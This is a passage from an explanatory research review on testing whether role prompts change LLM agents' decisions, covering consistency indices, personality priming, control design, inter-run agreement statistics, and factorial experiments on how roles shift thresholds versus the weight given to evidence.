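The classifier's mistakes suggest that the roles may still have worked after the story changed. After training on the IT game, it labelled 96.7% of the agents in the disease game as sociable. Talking was rare in the IT game, so an agent that talked a lot there probably had the sociable role, but nearly every agent in the disease game talked a lot. A role could still have made its agent more talkative than the others in the same game without the classifier detecting it.

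The *Behavioral Consistency Index* removes this shift between games. Wang and colleagues summarised behaviour with 16 features, including the share of actions used for talking, the proportion of locations visited and how often the agent backtracked. For each role *p*, game *g* and feature *f*, they calculated how far the role's average *b* was from the average for that game:

$$z_{p,f}^{(g)} = \frac{b_{p,f}^{(g)}-\mu_f^{(g)}}{\sigma_f^{(g)}}$$

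Here *μ* is the feature's mean within the game and *σ* its standard deviation. They then correlated the role's 16 scores in one game with its 16 scores in another, and averaged the result over the three pairs of games:

$$\mathrm{BCI}_p=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{g<h}\mathrm{corr}\left(z_p^{(g)},z_p^{(h)}\right)$$

An index near 1 means the role departs from the average in the same way in every game. An index near 0 means its departures have little in common, and a negative index means they tend to reverse between games.

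A *behavioural anchor* is a feature on which a role differs from the average by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction, in all three games. For the sociable role on GPT-4o, talking is an anchor, with scores of 0.31 in the disease game, 0.88 in the IT game and 0.72 in the mansion game. Wang and colleagues also use the term for words in the role description, such as "conversation", that directly match an available action. The "big-picture" role favoured overall concepts over details, which doesn't correspond to any particular action, and it was the only role whose index was consistently negative.

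Across the 30 combinations of role and model, the number of anchors explained 65% of the variation in the index. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the number of anchors and the index are both calculated from the same 16 scores. A role with many departures in the same direction will almost automatically have similar profiles in different games.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the wording causes the consistency by rewriting the sociable role without its action words. "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" became "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". On GPT-4o, the index fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

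The percentage overstates the result. When the researchers shuffled the role labels at random, 5% of the results were above 0.33, and no role on GPT-4o reached that level in the main experiment. The sociable role carried over well on Llama, with an index of 0.80, but the researchers did not test the rewrite there. Most of the drop came from one pair of games. The rewrite was also much harder to read, so the jargon itself may have weakened the role.

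A second rewrite, of a role that covers every source once, reduced the index from 0.86 to 0.37, with much stronger statistical support. But the same role had an index of about zero on GPT-4o in the main experiment, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Both rewrites support the idea that concrete words help a role carry over, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much.

A developer also can't predict consistency by counting action words. The "quick" role contained none of the words on the researchers' list but ranked second on the index, while the role that covered every source contained four and ranked ninth. This may be because those four words applied to every kind of action. An anchor seems to work by favouring some of the available actions over others. For the safety engineer, "reads the raw test logs before the summary" does this if the agent can open both, while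 "thorough" could mean almost anything. The rankings also differed greatly between models, so a developer who changes the model should test the role again.

### Priming with personality types

*Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (Besta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) uses much broader descriptions. Its framework, MBTI-in-Thoughts, assigns an agent one of the 16 types in the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality scheme whose scientific validity many psychologists question. Each type combines four preferences, such as Thinking over Feeling and Introversion over Extraversion. The prompt can name the type, or describe it at length without naming it, covering areas such as communication, leadership and handling stress.

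Besta and colleagues first checked the priming with a 60-question online personality test. GPT-4o mini's results mostly separated the types as intended. But the prompt for each question contained four sample answers that matched the assigned type, such as an introvert disagreeing with a statement about enjoying impromptu parties. The model could have passed by following these examples.

The writing task has a similar problem. Qwen3-235B wrote stories in response to 100 prompts, and a model judge rated the stories by Feeling types as more emotional, more personal and more likely to end happily. But before writing each story, the agent had to explain how its personality related to the task, and the instructions said that referring to its traits was "absolutely necessary". The experiment shows that role text can get a model to write in character when the instructions also tell it to do so.

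The games provide better evidence because the agents had to act. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agents' descriptions never mentioned the game, but GPT-4o agents with Thinking types defected in about 90% of rounds, compared with about 50% for those with Feeling types.

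The descriptions do mention closely related motives, though. One Feeling type, for example, values harmony and often puts other people's needs first, which in this game fairly directly suggests cooperating. The prompt also asked each agent to choose an action that fit its personality, among other things. Besta and colleagues did not vary the payoffs within the game, so the result can't show whether a Feeling agent gave the other player's points more weight or was more willing to cooperate regardless of the points. Each agent's later choices also depended on its opponent's earlier moves, so the agents did not all face the same evidence.

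Besta and colleagues report that Thinking types changed strategy less often, and interpret this as more stable planning. But an agent that defects nine times out of ten can't switch often, so this result adds little information beyond the defection rate. They also found little variation between types on standard benchmarks of facts and reasoning, and suggest that personality has less effect on such tasks.

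### Is a role more than an instruction?

The more concretely a role names an action, the more reliably it seems to produce that action, and the less it differs from an ordinary instruction. For example, Wang and colleagues set out to test personality descriptions in the three games, but the reminder for the sociable role began "Start with conversations to get oriented", which is an instruction.

A role may be just an indirect instruction. If so, "You worry more about a missed hazard than about a late launch" works only as far as the model can translate it into an action, and the developer would do better to state that action directly. Much of the evidence fits this reading, including the finding that Okada and colleagues' agents avoided risk when their role stated an intention to avoid it. The consistency index can't rule it out, because several of the index's 16 features measure some form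 of talking. An agent that merely obeyed the instruction to start with conversations could score well without any broader change in how it investigated.

On the other reading, concrete words make a role easier to apply, but the role is useful mainly because it covers cases that nobody wrote down. The rule about overheated units doesn't help with a battery whose casing swells without getting hot. A model that has learned how safety engineers think might notice the swelling and treat it as a reason to delay. A role would then briefly convey many instructions, including some that the developer couldn't have listed. The "quick" role offers some support for this reading, since the agent behaved fairly consistently under it without any of the listed action words, although the role's reminder did include instructions to skim and move efficiently. The data scientist role in Ji and colleagues' experiment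 is another hint, since it prompted a medical warning that nothing in the role mentioned.

The first reading has better support, mainly because most experiments measure the behaviour that the role describes or something close to it, so they could hardly have found the wider effects that the second reading predicts. A fairer test would compare an agent given only the rules with one given the same rules and the engineer description, using files with hazards that the rules don't cover. (Bai and colleagues made a related comparison when they tested the components of their surgical personas separately.) If the two agents treat the swollen casing alike, the description isn't helping with that hazard. If the second agent recommends a delay more often, the developer still has to check files with no hazard, because a description that makes the agent delay everything would produce the same result.

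## Testing whether the role changes decisions

A fixed-evidence test gives the safety engineer role and a neutral control the same launch files and compares their recommendations. The recommendations can differ because of the role, but also because of chance, the length of the prompt, a single phrase in the role or a quirk of one model. The company has to plan for these other causes before anyone sees a result.

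### Planning the comparison

The company should start by choosing the outcome it will compare. A review contains a verdict, a list of hazards, a tone and perhaps some requests for more tests. If the company compares all of them, it will probably find a difference by chance. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) showed how much results can depend on a researcher's choices. The study used 2,430 versions of an experiment to test models for anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by reporting only some of them.

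Vaccaro recommends recording the main outcome, the exact prompts, the model version and how refusals will be handled before collecting any data. The record should also include how many prompts the researcher tried during development. A developer who writes fifteen versions of the safety engineer prompt and tests only the most dramatic one will overestimate the effect of a typical version.

The material then has to stay the same for every agent. In a system with tools or several agents, the search results and the other agents' comments have to be generated once and replayed. Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, had teams of agents answer questions independently and reused those first answers under every style of leadership, so differences in the first answers could not favor any style. A program can check that only the role has changed. *All four leading LLMs talk more than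 they listen* (2026) compared simulated help-seekers with and without a personality profile, and used a program to confirm that their biographies and tasks were identical to the byte.

Removing that profile also shortened the prompt from 6,243 characters to 1,723. When a control is much shorter than the role, a difference in decisions could come from the prompt's length as well as its content. Filler text helps separate these effects. *The Quine Test* (2026) used 529 words about ocean currents as a placebo system prompt. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) compared reminders of a trading agent's instructions with regulatory boilerplate of the same length. Filler may have effects of its own, so it is safer to use both a filler control and a short control than filler alone.

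### Repeating, rewording and changing the model

A single answer from each agent proves little, because a model can change its answer from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 graded the same material three times on one benchmark and gave the same judgement every time in only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) repeated each question 50 times and found that additional runs helped less and less beyond about 20. It also helps to run the control twice and compare the two runs, as *The Quine Test* did with its baseline. The role's effect should be clearly larger than the difference between those runs.

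Running the same files repeatedly can't replace testing a variety of files. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that treating responses from one model as independent observations increases the risk of false positives. If the company runs each of 20 files three times, it has 20 cases to compare, not 60.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change what an agent says. *Read and Ignore* (2026) let agents decide what to do with a set of files. In one scenario, Qwen2.5-7B said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. Its broader behaviour was more stable, as it kept re-reading files and rarely wrote any.

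*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reworded a native-speaker role and found that the main effects kept their direction but varied in size and statistical significance. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) found that the difference between high and low conscientiousness held across poetic, academic and childlike wordings. A developer who has tested only one wording therefore has more reason to trust the direction of an effect than its exact size.

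A rewording also has to preserve the role. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) accepted rewordings of its test questions only if they kept the meaning and the task's constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording substantially. An effect that holds under a few such rewordings may still disappear under others.

The company should also repeat the test with a second model. When Abdullahi and colleagues compared bold and cautious physician roles, for example, some models chose emergency care more often in the bold role and others in the cautious one.

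### Comparing case by case

Suppose the engineer and the control each recommend a delay for half of the files. They may agree on every file or disagree on every file, and the overall rates would be the same either way. The company should therefore subtract the control's rate from the engineer's for each file and look at the differences.

Pairing also shows how strong the evidence for a difference is. In the tumour-board experiment by Stifini and colleagues, the majority vote of the three specialists matched the real board slightly more often than the prompt that simulated the whole board. The two methods differed in only 10 of the 100 cases, with the vote correct in 7 and the simulated board in 3. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

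### A surgical department with four kinds of chair

Bai and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They took 20 published case reports of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord, and removed the treatment decision and everything after it from each. Seven agents simulating a spine surgery department then discussed the cases.

A resident, a radiologist, a neurologist, an anaesthetist and a rehabilitation physician reported on each case and its risks. The researchers generated these reports once and reused them word for word in every run. The deputy then presented options and objections, the rehabilitation physician replied, and the chair chose whether to operate now, order more tests first, use conservative care (treatment without surgery), postpone the decision or ask for another round of discussion.

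Only the prompts of the chair and its deputy varied. The consultative chair had to seek junior colleagues' opinions and respond to their objections. The autocratic chair had to rule quickly and dismiss objections, and the avoidant chair had to magnify risks and shift responsibility to the family. The neutral chair's prompt gave no instructions for running the meeting. Each of the four chairs handled 20 cases three times, for a total of 240 runs. Another 120 runs used versions of the three personas that described only traits.

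| Chair | Operate now, under rules | Surgery intended, under rules | Operate now, under traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | 100% | – |
| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 15% |

The autocratic chair operated more often than the neutral chair in 13 of the 20 cases and less often in none. In the other seven, the neutral chair operated every time, so the rate couldn't rise. If the persona had no effect, an increase and a decrease would have been equally likely in each of the 13 cases that differed, and all 13 would have been increases in about one in 8,192 experiments. The avoidant chair operated less often than the neutral chair in all 17 cases where the neutral chair ever operated. The neutral prompt was much shorter than the other two, but length alone can't explain effects in opposite directions.

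The personas mainly changed the timing of surgery. A run counted as planning surgery if the chair operated immediately, judged surgery to be indicated, or expected its tests to lead to surgery. By that measure, even the avoidant chair, whose prompt told it to prefer the non-operative option, planned surgery in 88% of runs. It chose conservative care in only 2 of 60 runs and ordered more tests in nearly all the others.

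This helps to reconcile the result with the tumour-board experiment, where the kind of treatment was also fairly stable. Stifini and colleagues gave the model titles without rules of conduct and did not let it defer to another multidisciplinary discussion, which left less room for differences in timing.

The consultative result is less clear. The consultative chair operated 5 percentage points less often than the neutral chair, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 points below to 12 above. The traits version operated 17 points less often than the control, but both differences could be due to chance. The persona may have had a modest effect that 20 cases were too few to detect.

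### Traits against rules

The rules themselves may have suggested the decisions. The autocratic chair's rules included a sample reply to objectors, "that the compression is unambiguous and that conservative management would only waste time", which favours surgery. The avoidant chair's rules named a preferred treatment.

The traits version is therefore better evidence that a description of character can change a decision. Bai and colleagues banned words such as "surgery", "conservative", "test" and "family" from its descriptions. The autocratic description mentioned a strong need for closure and self-esteem that depends on being right, while the avoidant one mentioned anxiety and fear of blame. The autocratic description had 57% of the autocratic rules' effect on operating now (21 of 37 points), and the avoidant description had 76% of the avoidant rules' effect (42 of 55 points).

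Other behaviours persisted less consistently after the switch to traits. A *red flag* here is a finding the neurologist marked as a possible complication for the decision, and a *contingency* is a fallback plan. The last column of the table shows whether the rules mentioned the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neutral | Rules | Traits | In the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | No |
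| Autocratic: red flags left unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% | No |
| Autocratic: plans with a contingency | 98% | 40% | 100% | Yes |
| Avoidant: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Avoidant: runs that involved the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% | Yes |

The traits had the expected effect on how soon a chair committed to a decision and, for the avoidant chair, on how much it checked. They did not make the autocratic chair ignore red flags or drop its fallback plans, and they rarely made the avoidant chair pass the decision to the family. Bai and colleagues point out that these behaviours would break norms of clinical practice, and suggest that safety training may suppress them. They propose repeating the traits test on models with less safety training.

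A simpler explanation, much as with behavioural anchors, is that the model has to infer actions from a trait, whereas a rule states them. This fits the family result well, since a chair that wants to spread responsibility can do so in several ways. It fits the red-flag result less well, because the share of flags left unaddressed did not change even though the autocratic description included a tendency to stop weighing evidence once the chair had formed a view. Both explanations could be partly right.

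The way the chair received the evidence also mattered. The program gave the chair a separate list of the red flags that the neurologist thought should affect the decision. The neutral chair acted on 96% of these and the autocratic chair, under rules, on 76%, but only nine cases had such flags and the difference was not statistically reliable. Neglect clearly increased only when the count included less important flags, which appeared only in the transcript. A company that wants to know whether a role makes an agent overlook evidence should leave some of it in the middle of a long file, where the agent has to notice it.

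### When agreement between runs means little

An agent that recommends a delay for every battery will give consistent answers across runs, so its consistency doesn't measure how well it distinguishes one battery from another. The chair experiment shows a milder version of this problem.

Under the neutral chair, all three runs of a case gave the same ruling in 50% of cases. Under the autocratic chair, that figure rose to 85%. The autocratic department looks much more reliable, but 56 of its 60 rulings were to operate now and the other 4 were to order tests first. If each run had drawn its ruling at random in those proportions, ignoring the patient, three runs would have agreed with a probability of

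$$0.933^3 + 0.067^3 \approx 0.81$$

So most of the agreement follows from the chair's strong preference for operating. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this. It compares the share of pairs of runs that agree on the same case, $\bar{P}$, with the share expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when runs always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts. Under the autocratic chair, 17 cases were unanimous, so all three pairs of runs agreed. The other three cases split two to one, so one pair in three agreed. That gives

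$$\bar{P} = \frac{17 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{20} = 0.900, \qquad P_e = 0.933^2 + 0.067^2 \approx 0.876, \qquad \kappa \approx 0.20$$

| Chair, under rules | All three runs agree | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

Kappa did not rise under any persona, but the confidence intervals were wide. The autocratic chair's kappa could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.54 below the neutral chair's to 0.34 above it, so the experiment can't rule out a real change in either direction. Bai and colleagues added this analysis after finalizing their plan and label it exploratory.

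Kappa becomes unstable when one answer dominates, and it can be low even when nearly all answers agree. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), one variable had 92% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.36, while another had 69% agreement and a kappa of 0.49. Bai and colleagues therefore rely more on the direct comparison with chance. Agreement exceeded the chance level by 25 points under the neutral chair and by about 4 under the autocratic one. Part of that difference is a ceiling effect, because chance agreement under the autocratic chair was already 81%, which left only 19 points to gain. The gain was about a third of the maximum possible under the neutral chair and about a fifth under the autocratic one. This difference is much smaller, but it still gives no sign that the autocratic chair made decisions more reliable.

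Case C7 shows that a chair can rule consistently while leaving out a possible diagnosis. A 75-year-old man had lost balance and walking ability over two years, with incontinence and mild cognitive decline. His brain scan suggested hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that can cause these symptoms, but draining some fluid had not markedly improved his walking. Neck scans showed a moderately narrowed spinal canal and further compression of the spinal cord when he moved his neck. The neutral chair chose surgery in one run, conservative care in another and more tests in a third. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation in all three runs, and none of its rulings mentioned hydrocephalus.

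The man's real doctors performed that operation too. His walking kept getting worse over the next year, and they then treated the hydrocephalus with a shunt that drains fluid from the brain. This doesn't prove the operation was a mistake, since nobody knows how he would have done without it. But a reader could tell from the neutral chair's inconsistent decisions that the case was difficult, and lost that warning when the autocratic chair made the same decision every time.

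Even a high kappa would not show that the rulings were correct. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had a model label texts five times and presented the kappa between runs as evidence that the labels were stable and reliable. The kappa does support stability, but a model that misunderstands a label the same way every time will also score well. When correct answers exist, researchers can separate stability from correctness as *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) does, by dividing the cases on which all runs agree into those where every run is right and those where every run makes the same mistake.

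### How far the result extends

Bai and colleagues could not make that division because they had no standard of correct care. The published treatment was one team's choice, and the researchers left clinicians to grade the rulings in a later review. The autocratic chair's 93% is therefore evidence that it ruled differently from the neutral chair, but not that it chose surgery too often.

The evidence was also not completely fixed, because the deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's and the chair read what the deputy said. With the autocratic chair, the deputy had instructions to offer one option and soften its disagreement, and its objections fell from 3.4 to 1.0 per run. This may explain some of the rise in immediate operations, but probably not all of it, because under the traits version the deputy still raised 3.0 objections per run and the chair still operated 21 points more often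 than the control. Changing only the chair's prompt would show how much the deputy contributed.

Every chair's prompt, including the control's, called the agent the department director, so the experiment tested leadership styles rather than the effect of a job title. A company that wants to measure the effect of the prompt "You are a safety engineer" can copy the method but can't assume the effect will be of similar size.

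The main runs used DeepSeek V4 Pro for the chair and deputy. The researchers repeated the rules version on 10 cases with GPT-5.6 Terra in those roles, and separately with reworded rules. Each combination ran once per case, so each ruling accounted for 10 percentage points. The table shows the percentage-point difference from the neutral chair in "operating now" rulings.

| Version, 10 cases | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
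|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | +37 | −57 |
| Second model | −10 | +30 | −50 |
| Reworded rules | −20 | +50 | −50 |

The autocratic and avoidant effects kept their direction and stayed large. This is fairly good evidence that they did not depend on one model or a few phrases, although two models are a small sample and the researchers did not repeat the traits version this way. The models may also have seen the published cases during training. Every chair would have had the same advantage, but a chair might have more or less influence over decisions on a remembered case than on a new one.

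### Threshold or weights

In the log-odds model of the launch decision, both strong personas look mostly like changes in the threshold *b*. The neutral chair chose to operate now in 34 of 60 runs, compared with 56 of 60 for the autocratic chair and 1 of 60 for the avoidant chair. Relative to the neutral chair, the autocratic persona raised the overall log-odds of operating now by about 2.4, and the avoidant persona lowered them by about 4.3.

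If only the threshold changed, the patients on whom the neutral chair operated most often should still be the most likely to have surgery under any other chair. The autocratic chair's decisions largely fit this pattern. It decided inconsistently on only three cases, the same three on which the neutral chair never operated. Across all 20 cases, the rank correlation between the two chairs' rates of operating was 0.65. The avoidant chair operated only once, on a patient on whom the neutral chair operated every time. That also fits, but one decision is little evidence of how the other 19 cases would rank.

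Some results suggest that the role changed more than the chair's threshold for acting. The avoidant chair judged surgery to be indicated in 53% of runs, compared with 93% for the neutral chair, so it differed in its assessment of the patients as well as in its readiness to act. The autocratic chair, under rules, left more red flags unaddressed, which could mean that it gave them less weight or that it wrote shorter rulings. Bai and colleagues held each patient's evidence constant, so they could not estimate how much weight each chair gave to a particular finding. They would have needed a second version of case C7, without hydrocephalus, to find out whether the autocratic chair gave that finding less weight.

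## Measuring whether the role changes the weight given to information

When an agent in the safety engineer role halts a launch that the neutral control would allow, the role may have changed either its threshold for halting or the weight it gives to the information. Running the same file again can't show which changed, and neither can counting the tests an agent orders or the red flags it leaves unaddressed, as in the surgical department.

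To measure how much weight a role gives to a piece of information, the company has to change only that piece and see how much the decision changes. A *factorial experiment* tests every combination of the facts under every role. With two facts, a severe fault and a high cost of delay, each launch file needs four versions: one with neither, one with only the fault, one with only the high cost, and one with both. The neutral control and the safety engineer each review all four.

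The facts have to vary independently, but in the company's records, severe faults may occur mostly in large launches that are also expensive to delay. Decisions on those files would show how an agent responds to the two facts together but not to either one alone, so the company will probably have to edit the files. When it removes a fault, it should replace it with an ordinary test result of similar length, so that length doesn't vary with the fault.

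If a fact moves the decision more under one role than under another, the role and the fact *interact*. Adding the role to the log-odds model gives

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + r\,(\Delta b + \Delta w_1 x_1 + \Delta w_2 x_2)$$

Here *p* is the probability of halting the launch. The variable *x*₁ is 1 if the file reports a severe fault and 0 otherwise, *x*₂ is 1 if it reports a high cost of delay and 0 otherwise, and *r* is 1 for the role and 0 for the neutral control. The role's effect on the threshold, Δ*b*, applies to every file. Its effects on the weights, the interactions Δ*w*₁ and Δ*w*₂, each apply only when the file contains the corresponding fact.

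### An invented example

Suppose the neutral control has *b* = −1, a weight of +2 on a severe fault and a weight of −1 on a high cost of delay. Role A raises *b* to 0 and leaves the weights unchanged. Role B keeps *b* = −1 but changes the weights to +3 and 0, so the agent gives more weight to a severe fault and none to the cost of delay. The numbers are all invented. The table shows how often each agent halts the launch.

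| File | Neutral control | Role A (threshold) | Role B (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severe fault, low cost of delay | 27% | 50% | 27% |
| Severe fault, low cost of delay | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| No severe fault, high cost of delay | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| Severe fault, high cost of delay | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Roles A and B behave identically on the two middle files. A company might well choose these files for a quick test because they are the clearest cases. One has a severe fault and is cheap to delay, while the other has no severe fault and is expensive to delay. Both roles would halt more launches than the control in this test, and the company could easily conclude that both give safety more weight.

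The roles differ on the first and last files. When there is no severe fault and the cost of delay is low, role A halts half of the launches, while role B halts the same share as the control. When there is a severe fault and the cost of delay is high, role B halts 88% of launches and role A halts 73%.

The company should compare the roles in log-odds, because percentages can suggest a change in weight where there is none. A severe fault multiplies the odds of a halt by about 7 for both the control and role A, so the two give faults the same weight, and by about 20 for role B. In percentages, the control and role A appear to differ. A severe fault raises the halt rate on the low-cost files by 46 percentage points for the control and 38 for role A, and on the high-cost files by 38 points for the control and 46 for role A. These figures differ only because the same change in odds moves the halt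 rate more when the decision is close.

A role that only makes an agent more decisive also changes how strongly every fact affects its decisions, so the company should check whether the weights have changed relative to each other. They clearly have in role B, because no cost of delay can offset a fault.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the company has written both roles and wants to tell them apart on the last file, where one halts 73% of launches and the other 88%. A standard approximation gives the number of runs needed for each role:

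$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 106$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 runs per role, the chance is below 25%. The first file needs only about 67 runs per role, because 50% and 27% are further apart.

Usually the company has one role and doesn't know whether it resembles A or B, so it has to estimate the weights from all four files. If the role changes the weight on faults as much as role B did, detecting the change takes roughly 100 runs per file with the role and 100 with the control, or about 800 in total. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many.

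Adding more facts increases the number of versions of a file, and five facts produce 32. Each version then needs fewer runs, because every run helps to estimate every weight, as long as the facts don't alter each other's weights. The runs should still cover many different batteries. Files on which an agent always makes the same choice are of little use, because a rate of 0% or 100% gives no finite estimate of the log-odds. A short pilot with the control can find files on which the choice is close enough to vary.

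Developers who can see a model's token probabilities can avoid most of these runs. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to choose between answers A and B, and calculated the log-odds from the probabilities of the two letters. This method can detect small effects without sampling hundreds of answers. But the more probable letter can differ from the answer the model would give in full, and the method leaves out any reasoning that an agent would write before deciding.

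Zhou and colleagues also found that, in models that had not gone through post-training, a trait placed inside a full personal profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. The length of the profile or the position of the trait may explain part of the loss. A weight estimated for "You are a safety engineer" may change when the company adds a page of biography, which is a reason to test the exact role text it intends to use.

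### Experiments that vary both the role and the information

Very few experiments have this design. The launch review needs one that puts an ordinary professional role in the system prompt and varies the facts of a case independently, but no such experiment appears to have been published.

The closest experiment is in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* by Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), which uses moral dilemmas where a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. The researchers generated 10,000 dilemmas by randomly varying attributes such as the people's age, sex and social status. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 then chose which group to save, both without a persona and with each of 14 personas, such as "You are a progressive person".

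For each persona, Kim and colleagues estimated nine preferences, including saving the young over the old and people of higher social status over those of lower. Each preference is the average change in the probability of saving a group when an attribute, such as age or social status, changes. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the attribute makes no difference.

GPT-4o favoured people of higher status when it had no persona. The conservative persona also tended to favour them, but the progressive persona reversed the preference. This is good evidence that a role can change the weight a model gives to information, because neither a greater readiness to pick one particular answer nor a general change in decisiveness could make higher status count against a person.

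The smaller changes are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues measured preferences as changes in probability, so a persona that only made a model choose more randomly would shrink all nine preferences. The word "progressive" also nearly names the preference that changed, since it implies a view about social status, whereas "safety engineer" implies much less about how to weigh a fault against a delay. The models are now old, and the personas came at the beginning of each prompt, which may not have quite the same effect as a system prompt.

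In the original survey, conservatives and progressives made similar choices in these dilemmas, but the two personas differed greatly in all three models. A model given a safety engineer role could likewise exaggerate, giving faults more weight than actual safety engineers do, so a change in the weights doesn't by itself show expertise.

Other studies use parts of this design. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) shows the model a user's political identity, a stated opinion, both, or neither, and runs each case with and without a persona in the system prompt. This can reveal whether a persona changes the model's response to either signal. Unlike the facts in a launch file, though, these signals are mainly about what the user thinks.

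Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a mathematical model of polite speech from cognitive science to estimate how language models weigh competing goals. The estimated weights shifted predictably when the models were prompted to prioritise certain goals. A prompt that gives only a job title doesn't specify which goals to prioritise, so the model has to infer them.

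### A risk parameter for eight roles

Okada and colleagues come closer to measuring how a role written as a system prompt changes a trade-off. Before choosing the three roles for their main foraging experiment, they gave each of eight roles to 50 agents. Every agent chose among nine locations 120 times. An agent earned *x*² points for choosing location *x* and lost 10 points if a predator attacked. The chance of an attack rose with *x*. The instructions included the point amounts but not this chance, so the agents had to learn it from experience.

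The researchers then fitted a model in which an agent values location *x* at

$$Q(x) = V(x)\,(x^2)^{\theta} - (1-V(x))\,10^{\theta}$$

Here *V*(*x*) is the agent's estimated chance of escaping attack, and *θ* is its attitude to risk. At *θ* = 1, the agent counts points at face value, so the 49 points at location 7 matter 4.9 times as much as the loss of 10. The ratio is about 1.7 at *θ* = 0.33 and about 9 at *θ* = 1.40. The table gives the results for five of the roles, along with a second fitted value, the learning rate, which measures how much each outcome changes the agent's estimate of the danger.

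| Role, in brief | Risk parameter *θ* | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sees risk-taking as unwise and leans towards the safer option | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wants the highest average payoff and weighs gain and loss evenly | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Sees risk-taking as worthwhile and leans towards the bolder option | 1.40 | 0.45 |
| Is confident about risk and intends to go for the high reward | 1.46 | 0.12 |

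People who did the same task had an average *θ* of 0.74, so the roles covered a range well below and well above the human average. But the second role did not produce the trade-off it describes. Its agents had a *θ* of 0.33, whereas an agent that maximised its average payoff would have a *θ* of 1. Okada and colleagues used this text as their risk-averse role in the main experiment, where its agents earned 7.7 points per solo trial, compared with 14.7 for the risk-seeking role. The agents may have cared too little about large rewards, or they may have overestimated the danger, which could partly appear as a low *θ* in the fitted model. In either case, the company can't infer an agent's weights from its role description.

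The first role in the table had an even cruder effect. All 50 of its agents chose location 1 on every trial, as did all 50 agents given a more strongly worded version. Their choices did not vary with the payoffs or with how dangerous the predator was. A *θ* of zero fits this behaviour, but so does a rule never to leave location 1. An agent's weights can't be estimated if it always makes the same choice, however many trials it completes.

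The results for the other roles are similarly ambiguous, because the fitted model has no threshold. If a role simply made an agent go two locations further, the fitted *θ* would be higher. The learning rate also fell sharply in the boldest roles, perhaps because those agents paid less attention to attacks, or perhaps because learning is hard to detect in agents that go far forward regardless. Bold and cautious agents visited different places, so they had different evidence about the danger. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change in risk-taking came from the weights.

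In a smaller comparison with ten agents per role, plain labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person" produced almost the same range of *θ* as statements of attitude and intention, from 0 to about 1.35. Broad personality statements produced a narrower range, from 0.07 to 0.92. For this trade-off, naming the relevant disposition seems to have worked about as well as stating intentions.

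### Recognising evidence and using it

Asking an agent which facts matter takes less work than testing how it weighs them, but the answers can mislead. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) show why in *What Counts as Evidence?*, where they gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and measured how often the models changed sides. In separate conversations, they asked the models which source had the better record.

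Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no net effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source and always sided with it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also identified it almost every time, but the swap moved their choices by only 6 and 33 percentage points. An agent given the safety engineer role may therefore list every fault in the file and still give those faults no more weight than the control does.

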